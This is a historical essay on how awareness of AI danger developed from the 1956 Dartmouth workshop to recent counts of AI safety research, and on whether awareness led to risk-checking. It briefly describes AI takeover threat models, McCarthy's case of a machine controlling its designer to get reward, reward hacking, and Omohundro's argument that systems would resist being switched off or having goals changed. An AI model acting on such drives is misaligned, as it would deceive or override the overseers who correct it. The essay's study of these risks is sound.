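# Awareness of AI danger since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, and whether it leads to better risk-checking

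## The claim that growing awareness brings better checking

In 2013 Jonah Sinick, a former researcher at the charity evaluator GiveWell, gave several reasons for thinking that the world would cope with the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI). Luke Muehlhauser's *Elites and AI: Stated Opinions* (2013) quotes his remarks at length. Two of his reasons were trends. He wrote that information about AI danger was "not very salient" at the time of the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, had become more salient since, and would continue to become more so. He also expected people to put a growing share of their effort into checking risks. AI danger, in the broad sense, is large-scale harm from AI systems, from accidents and misuse to human extinction. Sinick mainly had in mind existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

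The Dartmouth workshop was a summer meeting of mathematicians and scientists in Hanover, New Hampshire, with between three and eight people in the room on most days. John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon proposed it to the Rockefeller Foundation in 1955, apparently using the phrase "artificial intelligence" for the first time, according to the Computer History Museum's *The 1956 Dartmouth Workshop and its Immediate Consequences*. Dartmouth's own account, *The Research Conference Where AI Began*, dates the field's birth to the summer of 1956, which makes the workshop a natural starting point for a trend.

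### Muehlhauser's question about elites

Sinick was answering a question from Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of smarter-than-human AI. In *Will the world's elites navigate the creation of AI just fine?* (2013), Muehlhauser asked whether the world's leading decision-makers would manage human-level AI without the special efforts that the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the MIRI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thought necessary. Sinick argued that if people in power were going to do about as well as anyone could hope, extra work by outsiders would reduce the danger very little.

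Sinick's two trends were part of a longer list. He noted that only two nuclear weapons had been used in war, although more than 10,000 existed. He also argued that AI threatened people alive now, so even those who cared nothing for the far future had a motive to act. He thought that power tends to go to rational people, and increasingly so over time. Apart from the point about nuclear weapons, he meant these as reasons to think that humanity would handle the risk nearly as well as it could, which could still leave the risk high.

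He gave no data for either trend. On awareness of AI danger, he only compared 1956 with his own day. On checking, his only example was that Manhattan Project physicists had dismissed the possibility of a bomb igniting the atmosphere without much double-checking, which other readers disputed. He also argued that people enjoy important problems, and that checking risks is more important than most of what they would otherwise be doing. One reader answered that it is hard enough to get programmers to test their own software.

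Sinick's list also did not connect the two trends. He offered something like a mechanism only when readers pressed him. Concern about AI safety would spread among scientists and reach political leaders through advisers who listen to them. Leaders would then give grants and prestige to researchers who worked on it. Ten per cent of AI researchers, or fewer, might be enough, and some would join because they liked being prominent in a small field. He thought this would happen on its own, well before human-level AI was close.

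Muehlhauser had already sketched a more detailed argument for hope. He credited its basic structure to Carl Shulman, another writer on AI risk, but added that Shulman did not necessarily endorse the details. The first premise is that elites will probably take safety measures if visible signals precede advanced AI. In support, Muehlhauser wrote that elites acted on asteroids, that they devote large resources to climate change, that their selfish interests favour reducing AI risk, and that information is becoming more available, which is Sinick's first trend. The second premise is that visible signals probably will precede advanced AI, because new ideas usually need years of tweaking and performance in fields such as vision and speech has mostly improved along smooth curves. The last step is that the measures will work, because leaders can find the best expert opinion with crude markers such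 as Nobel prizes, early AI systems can help to make later ones safe, and arms races are not insurmountable.

Muehlhauser did not endorse this argument and pointed out that it was not deductively valid. He noted that elites often fail to act effectively despite plenty of warning, put the chance that AI would arrive without visible signals above 10%, and expected the elites' safety measures to be insufficient. In the June follow-up that quoted Sinick, he answered his own question with "probably not". Later that year, in a study of past cases for MIRI's *How well will policy-makers handle AGI?* (2013), Sinick himself judged the run-up to the 2008 financial crisis a small but significant challenge to the hopeful view.

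The doubt about visible signals has held up least well. Matthew Barnett's *My thoughts on the social response to AI risk* (2023), written late that year, listed an executive order from President Biden, a British summit on AI safety, congressional hearings and a statement on extinction signed by leading AI scientists, all while AI was still, in his words, "relatively harmless". (President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.) Barnett concluded that many stories of AI catastrophe had rested on a false "assumption of an inattentive humanity". He gave a 60–90% probability that the United States would adopt sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models before 2035. He still worried about the quality of regulation, because legislators who do not understand a technology easily regulate it badly, and he allowed that governments might act aggressively and still barely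 change the probability of extinction.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are far more pessimistic. In *Will there be warning shots?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call it "a fantasy" that a large enough shock would make the world function properly. They suggest that even a clear warning might produce a minimal response or one that backfires, as many people think happened with COVID. Neither side's argument still depends on the public never hearing of the danger, but they disagree about what people do once they have heard.

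### From a warning to a working check

"Awareness" is too coarse a word for that disagreement because it covers several conditions. For Sinick's hope to come true, information about the danger must exist and get people's attention, people must become concerned, some of them must check the risks, and the checks must be effective. Any of these conditions can fail even when the earlier ones are met.

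The first link would be broken if nobody had described the danger by the time somebody could act on it. With AI, the link held early. In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener published a warning about machines that pursue a purpose their makers did not really intend. Sinick later wrote a short post, *Norbert Wiener's paper "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation"*, saying he was struck by how much the paper overlapped with modern discussions of AI risk. That an interested reader was so struck by a warning more than fifty years old is a small piece of evidence about the next link.

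Salience is how readily information comes to the attention of the people who could act on it. A paper can sit in a library for decades without being salient to anyone. Political scientists often call an issue salient when many people begin attaching greater importance to it, as the politics site Good Authority explains. That definition includes concern, but Sinick's argument depends on separating concern from salience, since an engineer can hear about AI danger every week and still think it's silly.

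It also matters to whom the information is salient. *Risk Awareness Moments (Rams)*, an essay on how groups come to take AI risk seriously, notes that a safety agreement between AI companies might require awareness only among those companies' leaders, whereas national regulation might require it among people in government. Such people are hard to survey. Epstein and Segal (2000), in *Measuring Issue Salience*, faced the same difficulty with US Supreme Court justices, who do not fill in questionnaires about which cases matter to them, and proposed measuring media coverage instead. For AI danger, the corresponding measure is the attention share, which is the number of items about AI danger divided by the number of all items about AI in the same source and period. The link would appear not to hold if the share stayed negligible in the journals and newspapers that AI researchers and officials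 read, or if those people never mentioned the danger when asked an open question about AI.

Concern is the belief that a danger is serious. If awareness does not lead to concern, people can state the argument for a danger but give it little weight. Muehlhauser thought this happened a good deal in the early history of AI, since many people who believed AI was around the corner "didn't take safety very seriously". A survey that asks only whether respondents have heard of a danger cannot detect this lack of concern.

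Risk-checking is work done to find out whether an activity could cause serious harm, before or while it goes ahead. The sign of failure is that stated concern rises while staff, budgets and hours stay the same. Muehlhauser gave an example of this kind of failure in MIRI's *AGI outcomes and civilizational competence* (2014). At a meeting of influential people, someone proposed that countries copy one another's best practices, such as opt-out organ donation, which raises donation rates. Everyone agreed that the idea was obviously good but could never happen, and they moved on. A more recent essay, *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, argues that AI safety has the same problem of people knowing what would help but not doing it. It cites estimates by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. He put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% in a world roughly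 like the present one, with perhaps ten people inside each company trying to put safety measures in place, and at about 7% with a strong, enforced international agreement and a slowdown. These are one researcher's tentative guesses, and the essay puts little weight on the exact numbers, but they reflect a definite view that the largest gains would come from acting on what people already know.

Sinick's own measure of checking was the amount done "per hour of human capital available". This checking ratio is the skilled hours spent on risk-checking divided by all skilled hours available, including those of doctors and bridge engineers as well as programmers. His remark that 10% of AI researchers might suffice counts only the AI field in the denominator. The two ratios can move in opposite directions if the field grows faster than the number of people checking its work.

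Finally, a check can take place and still be worthless. An effective check is competent, independent of those who gain from the activity, and able to change or stop it. US bank regulators call a similar idea "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, calls for the people who scrutinise a bank's statistical models to have relevant expertise, enough independence to stay objective, and the standing to bring about changes. This standard is a little weaker than the definition above, because a bank's own employees can meet it even though they gain from the bank's business. The guidance is also not enforceable, and it excludes generative AI as too new and fast-changing. Still, it suggests three signs of failure at this last link: checkers miss what a competent outsider finds, their pay depends on a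 favourable result, or the activity carries on as before after a serious finding.

Even if all five links hold and every measure rises together, that would not show that attention produced the checks. More capable AI could be raising both attention and checking, by alarming the public and by giving companies commercial reasons to test what they sell. Barnett leaned toward this explanation for 2023. He thought impressive language models had prompted the political response far more than any campaign had. Cases where attention changed but capability did not would help separate the two explanations, as would comparisons of countries or companies with similar systems but different amounts of attention.

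### Two examples with invented numbers

Trends in attention and checking depend heavily on what the counts are divided by. For example, a newspaper archive might contain 1,000 articles about AI in one year, 10 of them about AI danger, and 20,000 some years later, 100 of them about danger. The number of articles about danger would have grown tenfold, but their share of AI coverage would have halved, from 1% to 0.5%.

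Both figures are correct, and which one is relevant to salience depends on how people come across the information. Someone who reads 200 articles about AI a year, chosen roughly at random, would have read about the danger twice in the first year and once in the second. Someone who searches for articles about the danger has ten times as many to find in the second year. If the number of casual readers has grown twentyfold along with the coverage, the total number of times they read about the danger is up tenfold, even though each of them reads about it less often. A decision-maker with fixed reading time is closest to the first case, which is the main reason to prefer the share when asking whether warnings reach the people who could act on them.

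The second example concerns checking. The capability figures are an arbitrary index, because no agreed unit exists.

| Invented figures | Earlier year | Later year |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled hours available | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 |
| Hours spent on checking AI | 1,000 | 6,000 |
| Checking ratio | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| AI capability (index) | 10 | 120 |
| Checking hours per unit of capability | 100 | 50 |

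This society's checking ratio has tripled, which is a great improvement by Sinick's measure. But its AI capability has grown twelvefold while its checking hours have grown sixfold, so each unit of capability gets half as much checking as before.

It is unclear whether that amounts to a decline in safety, because nobody knows how the need for checking grows with capability. Ten times the capability might require much less than ten times the work if better tools let checkers get more done in each hour, or much more if systems begin to fail in ways that older tests cannot catch. In his 2014 essay, Muehlhauser asked more generally whether humanity's competence keeps up with its capability, and whether competence jumps when capability does. His example was nuclear weapons. He thought people had not exactly handled them wisely, but had handled them wisely enough to avoid a global catastrophe so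 far.

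## Early warnings and how they were received, 1950 to 1980

Sinick's claim that AI danger was barely salient in 1956 fits the proposal that launched the Dartmouth workshop. In *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence*, McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues (1955) asked the Rockefeller Foundation for $13,500 so that about ten people could spend two months working out how machines might use language, form abstractions, solve problems and improve themselves. Neither their seven shared topics nor their four individual research plans mention danger or effects on society. The only trouble they foresaw was with the calculation. Rochester, for example, expected "chaos" from a program that ran a random number as an instruction every 10,000 steps, but only until the machine tried a forbidden operation or happened to stop.

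One of the seven topics was self-improvement, which later writers have treated as a likely way for people to lose control of AI. The proposers thought a truly intelligent machine would probably improve itself, and they considered schemes for doing this "worth further study".

A grant application is weak evidence of what its writers had in mind, because people asking for money have little reason to dwell on harm. One copy of the proposal has a mailing list attached, naming 47 people who took part in the workshop, visited it or had shown an interest in the subject. Norbert Wiener is not on the list, although several of the 47 were his colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). He had been warning about automatic machines since the late 1940s and was the best-known person in the field to do so, but his absence may have had nothing to do with his warnings.

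### Broadcasts and articles, 1951 to 1966

The mathematician Alan Turing raised the danger on British radio five years before Dartmouth. In *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), a talk for a BBC discussion programme called The '51 Society, he argued that once machines began to think they would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should then expect them to take control. In another talk that year, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he suggested that people might keep such machines subservient by turning off the power at strategic moments, but would still feel humbled as a species. He thought the danger "remote" but "not astronomically remote" and, according to *Mocking AI Panic* (2015), expected it within the next thousand years if it came at all.

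The second talk went out on the Third Programme, the BBC's highbrow station, as one of five by British computing pioneers. Jones (2004), in *Five 1951 BBC Broadcasts on Automatic Calculating Machines*, cites an estimate of about 90,000 listeners for a typical broadcast on the station, with academics and artists heavily over-represented. The audience was small but probably the right one for a warning. Jones found only one review of Turing's talk, and no reviews of the other four. The reviewer, Martin Armstrong of the BBC's weekly *The Listener*, disliked the idea of a thinking machine because he thought it a misuse of words, and "not, however, because it frightens me".

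Armstrong was responding to the main subject of the series. Douglas Hartree, the first speaker, told listeners that a computer carries out its instructions "literally and blindly". He quoted Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the nineteenth century that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. Max Newman, the second speaker, had reservations about her remark because a programmer often cannot predict the course of a calculation. Turing went further and said that people who give a machine its orders need not know what the consequences will be. Much of the argument about danger over the next decade depended on whether Lovelace was right.

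Wiener had already lost one chance to reach a large audience. In 1949 the Sunday editor of *The New York Times* invited him to describe what the ultimate machine age would be like, then asked for a rewrite, but the newspaper never printed the result. *The Machine Age* (Wiener, 1949) lay in MIT's archives until an independent scholar found it in December 2012. In a passage that Vice later quoted, Wiener wrote that every degree of independence given to a machine "is a degree of possible defiance of our wishes". Other newspapers did report his views. Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping with the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil".

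Wiener made his fullest statement in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in *Science* in May 1960 and adapted from a lecture to the American Association for the Advancement of Science the previous December. He began by rejecting the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that nobody has put into it. Programs that learned to play checkers (draughts) could beat the people who wrote them after 10 to 20 hours of play, using tactics nobody had foreseen. He granted that people might in principle come to understand every part of any machine they built. But because the machine works much faster than they do, they might understand it too late for their criticism to prevent damage.

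Wiener did not think an off switch would solve the problem, because someone has to know when to use it. His example was a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner might go bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped making bottles six months earlier. A learning machine trained on war games could do much more harm if the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, since it might win on points in a way that destroyed the country. Wiener concluded that if people cannot interfere with a machine once it is running, they had better be quite sure they have given it the purpose they really want. He urged scientists to use their imagination and to doubt that faster was always better, but he proposed no test or institution for checking a machine's purpose.

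Four months later, *Science* printed a refutation by Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who had written the best-known checkers program. Samuel wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (reprinted in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). He argued that it has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are its programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules. He kept to this view, telling social scientists in *Artificial Intelligence* (1962) that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years after the exchange, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he was still writing of Wiener's "later obsession with the dangers of automation".

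Samuel's reply is effective against the idea of a machine that develops a malicious will of its own, but it hardly addresses the bottle factory, where the machine has only the aim its programmer gave it and causes harm by pursuing that aim too literally. Samuel's own program was also awkward for his argument. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, credited it with helping to discredit the cruder versions of the doctrine that "you only get out what you put in", because it had learned to play far better than Samuel did.

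Even so, most warnings get less attention than this one, which a leading practitioner answered in the same journal within months. At about the same time, Paul Armer of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked largely for the US Air Force, collected current arguments about machine intelligence in *Attitudes Toward Intelligent Machines*. His paper became widely available in 1963 in the anthology *Computers and Thought*. Most of the arguments were about whether machines could think at all, and Armstrong had gone no further than that question in 1951.

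The subject reached business readers in October 1964, when *Fortune* published Gilbert Burck's *Will the computer outwit man* (Burck, 1964). According to *Researchers in 1964 were already warning about the risks of AI* (Kahn, 2024), Burck found fears of mass unemployment, and even of the end of human civilisation, among or around the scientists he wrote about. Burck agreed with Samuel that a computer's conclusions follow logically from its data and program. His own, milder worry was that people would still hand over important decisions, including moral ones, because the machine's judgements looked so neat. He wrote that a company that did so would be highly vulnerable to smart competitors. This counts as AI danger only in a broad sense, since it does not require a machine to escape human control.

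In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same in turn, leading to what he called an "intelligence explosion". The first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Much depended on that condition, but Good wrote little about it. Most of the paper is about how to build the machine, and he thought that human survival depended on building it soon.

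In 1966 Marvin Minsky, one of the four Dartmouth proposers, predicted that "a rapid evolutionary process will begin" once programs became capable of real self-improvement. In the same passage, which Scientific American has reprinted, he left open whether people could keep "some sort of control" of the machines, assuming that they would want to. The 1955 Dartmouth proposal, which he co-signed, treated self-improvement purely as a research topic.

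### Five days at Villa Serbelloni

In June 1972 ten men met at the Rockefeller Foundation's conference centre on Lake Como, in Italy, to discuss the social implications of machine intelligence. The foundation had also funded the Dartmouth workshop, and John McCarthy attended both meetings. In *The 'artificial intelligentsia' and its discontents* (2023), Rosamund Powell of the Alan Turing Institute reconstructed the 1972 meeting from the foundation's archive and the papers of its organiser, Donald Michie, who ran a machine intelligence department at the University of Edinburgh. Powell wanted to correct the account that the field's pioneers dismissed the dangers and a lone dissenter raised them.

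Michie spent almost two years arranging the meeting. His working title was "The Social Responsibility of the Machine Intelligence Worker", and in April 1971 he described its scope entirely in terms of threats: unemployment, damage to people's self-image, and military dangers. By the time the group met, "responsibility" in the title had become "implications", and the agenda also covered benefits.

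The other guests were Cordell Green of Stanford, Peter Landin of Queen Mary College in London, John Alan Robinson of Syracuse, Daniel Bobrow and Robert Taylor of Xerox, Peter Will of IBM, Takayasu Ito of Mitsubishi Electric, and Lord Balfour of Burleigh, a director of the Bank of Scotland. Balfour came as a "lay assessor" and was the only one without a background in the field. Michie insisted that his wife, the psychologist Jean Hayes Michie, was a full member of the conference, but the centre's director, William Olson, classed her with the other wives as a "non-conferee". Olson thought the group badly needed social anthropologists, political scientists and philosophers.

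The reading list was narrow too. It included Good's paper, a 1971 essay on social implications by the psychologist Richard Gregory, and a recent article from *Science* by Joseph Weizenbaum, a computing professor at MIT. It also included two technical papers that do not mention social implications. Powell notes that Michie left out Wiener's 1960 paper. That paper was the best-argued warning available on the conference's exact subject, and it had been published twelve years earlier in a journal that all these men could easily get.

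The group nevertheless produced a list of risks that still seems relevant today. Green's unpublished outline includes a loss of freedom as machines take over people's decisions, a loss of control because nobody can understand the systems, city-wide control networks that disregard human values, and computer aids for "political megalomaniacs". It also includes a "democratic tyranny" based on better techniques of detection, persuasion and coercion, and "international cut-throat competition in machine intelligence". The group was unsure whether to welcome or fear the possibility that people would merge with computers into "mixed societies". Powell does not report extinction as one of the risks, but Michie handed out a questionnaire that included a question about an ultimate "take-over" by machines.

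The group also discussed what to do, and Green recorded proposals for states to monitor large databases and control access to them. Summarising the meeting in *Nature* in February 1973, Michie described city dwellers who come to depend on systems that nobody can fully understand or control. He suggested auditing procedures for computer programs, research on programs that could understand other programs, and programs to teach people how to use intelligent systems. Auditing is a form of risk-checking, and Michie, a leading researcher, was recommending it in a leading journal half a century before auditing programs became a business.

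But the group did not commit to any of this. In its signed conclusion, it acknowledged "a wide range of increasingly important social consequences" from computing and automation, but asked for more time, until machine intelligence had "developed to any significant degree". Michie asked for £4,000 to continue with a two-year study, although Balfour warned him that there "seemed rather little support" for it among the others. He tried to hold a follow-up conference on the Greek island of Spetses in 1974, 1975 and 1976, but failed each time for lack of money and participants. By then his main correspondent on the subject was Balfour, the banker. He raised the subject again at a workshop in Leningrad in 1977, and sometime before 1984 he proposed an Edinburgh course with a segment on the social aspects of AI.

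### Why McCarthy wanted to wait

Margaret Boden, a philosopher of AI, wrote in 2016 that McCarthy refused to go to Lake Como because it was too early to speculate. Powell found that he did go, as an expert speaker. The phrase "too early to speculate" comes from Boden's book, not the conference papers, but it fairly describes part of McCarthy's view.

McCarthy had explained his position to Michie in April 1972. He thought it was probably possible to make programs more intelligent than people in every way, but that it might take five years or five hundred, because some of the fundamental discoveries had yet to be made. He was not worried about machines developing a human-like desire for power, since someone would have to make the effort to program it in. He was more wary of systems that improved themselves without anyone understanding the improvements. He observed that for a machine programmed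 to get its designer to press a reward button, controlling the designer might be easier than pleasing him, a problem that researchers still worry about. He added that existing work of that kind was too primitive to be dangerous.

He argued that policy could wait because, by the time people understood AI well enough to build it, they would know far more about the consequences of each policy and could ask the machine itself. He doubted that the meeting would be much use and told Michie that they might just waste each other's time.

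The weak point in this argument is the plan to ask the machine for advice. An intelligent system's advice is valuable only if the system is trying to give good advice, and McCarthy's own reward-button example shows how it might not be. He preferred to build AI by first understanding intelligence and then programming it, which would have let people follow what the machine was doing. But most researchers eventually replaced hand-written rules with neural networks, which learn from data and whose workings even their developers only partly understand.

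### What 67 computer scientists thought of a takeover

Michie also surveyed his colleagues' views. At Villa Serbelloni he gave everyone the same questionnaire on the first and last days. He asked when machines would reach "intelligence approximating that of adult humans", on a scale from five to fifty years, whether human intellectual and cultural life would be enhanced, be unaffected or "atrophy", and about the "risk of an ultimate 'take-over'". Powell reports that Michie put the same questions to 67 British and American computer scientists in or near the field.

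Michie did not print the full wording in *Nature*, and he gave the results of the takeover question only in words. About half of those who answered it chose "negligible", most of the rest "substantial", and a few "overwhelming". Most respondents also thought that success would enhance human culture rather than cause it to atrophy. According to AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, their answers on timing were split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

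Michie's figures are weak evidence that half of a leading research community considered a takeover a substantial risk or worse. He did not say how he chose the 67 people or how many of them answered the question. If all of them answered, a little over 30 thought the risk more than negligible. If only 40 answered, about 20 did. Nobody defined "takeover", and "substantial" might have meant a 5% chance to one person and 50% to another, which is why later surveys of AI researchers have asked for probabilities.

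The poll is also better evidence that respondents were concerned about machine takeover than that they often thought about it, since someone who had never considered it could still tick "substantial" when a form raised the subject. The answers do show that the field, when asked, did not dismiss the idea as too silly to take seriously. Unlike the polls of the general public in the 1970s, this one went to people who could build the systems or check them.

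### Weizenbaum and his reviewers

Weizenbaum had become well known in the 1960s for ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a psychotherapist by turning people's statements into questions. He was disturbed that people confided in it, and that some psychiatrists thought such programs might treat patients. In the 1972 article that Michie put on his reading list, he complained that essays on computers and society typically relied on computer scientists to protect the public from harm. He wanted people to look at the side effects of computing, especially its effect on how human beings see themselves.

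Weizenbaum's *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) turned this into an attack on his own profession, whose leaders he called the "artificial intelligentsia". He argued that computers ought not to do some kinds of work, even if they can, because the work calls for human judgement and understanding. He also warned about programs so large and so often patched that nobody understood them any longer, though people still obeyed their results. In his account people give power to machines, much as Burck had feared, rather than machines seizing it.

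The field's most prominent people read Weizenbaum's book and answered it in print, but their replies were hostile. McCarthy called his review "An Unreasonable Book" and objected to what he saw as vague moralising against science. The review appeared in a newsletter for AI researchers, along with comments by Benjamin Kuipers and a response from Weizenbaum. Michie accused Weizenbaum of "demagogy" and declared his belief that reason, knowledge and technology were on balance forces for good.

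The two sides of the quarrel had a surprising amount in common. Powell points out that the Serbelloni group had also worried about incomprehensible programs, side effects and people's image of themselves. They disagreed about whether to trust the research programme. Because the warning came with an attack on the whole programme, the researchers in it could easily treat the warning as just part of that attack, and the reviewers spent their effort defending science rather than discussing how anyone might audit a program.

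### Unnoticed or postponed?

One reading of this history is that AI danger was not salient before 1980. The Dartmouth proposal fits this reading, as do the single review of Turing's talk, the essay that *The New York Times* never ran and the absence of Wiener's paper from the Serbelloni reading list. Hindsight also makes the early warnings look more prominent than they were. There are only about a dozen items described above over a quarter of a century, and historians found some of them only by searching archives.

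The other reading is that leading researchers knew about the danger and put off dealing with it. This seems closer to the truth for those at the top of the field, at least from the mid-1960s. Samuel had read Wiener closely enough to write a refutation. Minsky and McCarthy, two of the four Dartmouth proposers, had each described how people might lose control. Much less evidence survives about ordinary programmers or the officials who funded the research, and the first reading may well be correct for them.

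Sinick was therefore roughly right about the workshop itself, but the difference between the readings affects whether the trend justifies his optimism. If nobody had heard of the danger, publicizing it should help. But McCarthy had heard of it, had thought about it harder than almost anyone, and still concluded that nothing needed doing yet. More attention to the danger would not have changed his mind, though it might have produced a rival with a different view or a funder who insisted on an audit.

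Powell attributes the delay to money and politics, and calls the claim that it was too early "disingenuous". Her evidence on money mostly concerns Michie. While he was planning the meeting, the applied mathematician James Lighthill was preparing a report for the British government that criticised Michie's work in particular and urged a shift of funding away from robots. Michie knew what was coming, and over the same months his agenda expanded from threats to include benefits. On politics, she argues that the researchers' caution rested on bold speculation of their own, such as McCarthy's confidence that AI would one day identify the best policies.

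Concern about funding is a plausible reason for the change of agenda, but a less plausible one for the decision to wait. Michie had the most to fear from Lighthill, yet he was the one who kept trying to continue the work. The Americans and Ito did not depend on the British research council. The reasons McCarthy gave Michie in private look sincere, so "disingenuous" seems too strong in his case. Powell herself says more research is needed to establish how funding and belief combined for each participant.

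There is also a good case that waiting was sensible. No system in 1972 could have taken control of anything. The programs Michie surveyed in *Nature* solved toy puzzles, identified chemical compounds and pushed boxes between rooms. He admitted that inductive generalisation, which he considered central to intelligence, was still the least understood capability. Safety methods for those programs might not have carried over to neural networks. Perhaps a third of the people Michie polled expected human-level machines in about 20 years, and they were wrong. Work on AI danger would also have used money and talent that could have gone to dangers already killing people.

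This defence works much better for machine takeover than for the rest of Green's list. Surveillance, coercion and dependence on software that nobody understood could all arise without human-level intelligence, and Michie expected the control networks to "develop anyway" out of ordinary computing. Auditing programs and teaching students about the risks would have taken little effort. Even for takeover, waiting makes sense only if there is a way to tell when to stop. The Serbelloni group did not say what would count as a "significant degree" of development, or who would reconvene the group when it was reached.

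## Publications on AI danger and how they are counted

For more than thirty years after Michie's group failed to meet again, most warnings about AI were single essays with little connection to one another. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave one of the best known as a talk at a NASA symposium in 1993. He took up Good's intelligence explosion, called it the "singularity" and predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. In 2000 Bill Joy, the chief scientist of Sun Microsystems, reached a much larger audience through *Wired* magazine. He thought that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology might make people an endangered species. He proposed that researchers give up some lines of work altogether, but neither his essay nor Vinge's gave AI researchers a technical problem to work on.

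Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, came closer in 2008 when he argued, contrary to McCarthy's view in 1972, that nearly any goal would give a machine something like a desire for power. Everitt, Lea and Hutter (2018) summarise the reasoning in *AGI Safety Literature Review*. Whatever a system's goal, the system is more likely to achieve it if it has more resources, improves itself, and prevents anyone from switching it off or changing the goal. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that equals or exceeds people at a wide variety of mental tasks.) Nick Bostrom built on this argument in *Superintelligence* (2014), a bestseller that brought the subject to general readers.

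"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016), by researchers at Google, OpenAI and two universities, changed who could write about AI danger. According to Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, it turned the philosophers' worries into a technical agenda of five problems: harmful side effects, reward hacking, supervising systems at scale, exploring safely, and coping with conditions unlike those in training. Reward hacking is the same problem as McCarthy's reward button, but a graduate student could now demonstrate it in a simulated game and send the result to a conference.

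Reviews of the literature date its growth to about this time. Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020), in *AI safety*, found a significant increase in research since 2015. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025) reports that work on giving AI human values began in earnest around the same year, and *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports growth since 2016. The influence of Bostrom's book and "Concrete Problems" could explain these dates, but so could the spread of deep learning, equally well, which *AI Safety for Everyone* gives as a partial cause.

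The wider readership made attention to AI danger harder to measure. Everitt and colleagues noted that in a 2017 research agenda from the University of California, Berkeley, "the connection to AGI has all but vanished". Once "safety" included ordinary reliability, the number of safety papers could rise without anybody thinking more about large-scale harm.

### Word frequencies in books

The simplest measure is how often a word appears in the millions of books that Google has scanned. Nerlich (2024), in *Superintelligence*, looked up the word "superintelligence" and found that its frequency was nearly flat until about 2014, then rose sharply. She also found that Google searches for the word spiked most in 2020, when a film of that name came out. The oldest uses of the word, from 1822, refer to God. Researchers therefore need to check what a word meant before treating its frequency as a sign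 of anything.

Pechenick, Danforth and Dodds (2015), in *Characterizing the Google Books corpus*, describe two deeper faults. The collection resembles a library with one copy of each book, so Bostrom's bestseller has no more weight than an unread book of the same length. Scientific texts also made up a growing share of the collection during the twentieth century. The capitalised word "Figure", as in chart captions, overtook "figure" in the 1960s because of this growth, not because people had become more interested in figures. Any technical term may therefore become more frequent partly because the collection contains a larger share of technical books. Book frequencies can show roughly when writers took up a word, but they cannot give an attention share, because they do not separate books about AI from all the others.

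### How to count the papers

Counting research papers allows a proper share, but each step involves a choice that can change the answer.

Counting publications on AI danger starts with choosing a database. Large citation databases cover journals in every field, though often only articles with English titles or abstracts. The proceedings of a few leading conferences are easier to compare from year to year, but they leave out workshop papers, company reports and blog posts. The preprint repository arXiv contains much of that missing work and makes it available sooner. Roytburg and Miller avoided arXiv, partly because preprints are not peer reviewed and partly because using it would have led them to count many papers twice, once as a preprint and once as a conference paper.

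Researchers then search for candidate papers and remove false matches. Roytburg and Miller searched 102,329 conference papers for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, had a language model judge each match, and kept 6,442 papers. Matches need this check because "alignment" can mean lining up two images, and "bias" is an everyday term in statistics. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, counts arXiv preprints by topic. It had to drop the bare word "interpretability" as a search term because it matched nearly all of machine learning. Narrower terms for research on the inner workings of models matched about 34 preprints from 2020 and 657 from 2025.

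Newer studies have a language model read all the text instead of searching it for keywords. *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) used this method on the titles and abstracts of 69,290 papers from ten conferences. A second model agreed with the main one on 98% of decisions about whether to keep a paper as safety or ethics, but on only 85% of decisions about whether safety or ethics was a real aim of the paper or just a side note. One author then labelled by hand all 131 cases where the models disagreed on a label that mattered, and sided with the main model in 96. In the initial screening, the main model's only mistakes were keeping papers it should have dropped, and a second pass removed many papers of that kind.

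Finally, the figures depend on what counts as an AI paper. *Scientific Discovery in the Age of AI and Supercomputing* (2025) cut a list of 364 terms to 203 and found 5,193,154 publications since 2000 in Scopus, a large citation database. One of the terms with the most matches was "image processing", with 579,306 publications. Removing it could shrink the total by up to a ninth and raise a topic's share of AI papers by up to an eighth, even with no new papers on that topic.

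### Is it 2%, and is it rising?

The most often quoted figure comes from Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research trends. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, published in 2024, estimated that researchers released about 30,000 AI safety articles between 2017 and 2022, or 2% of all AI research. Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* put the share at 5% for American authors and 1% for Chinese authors between 2017 and 2021.

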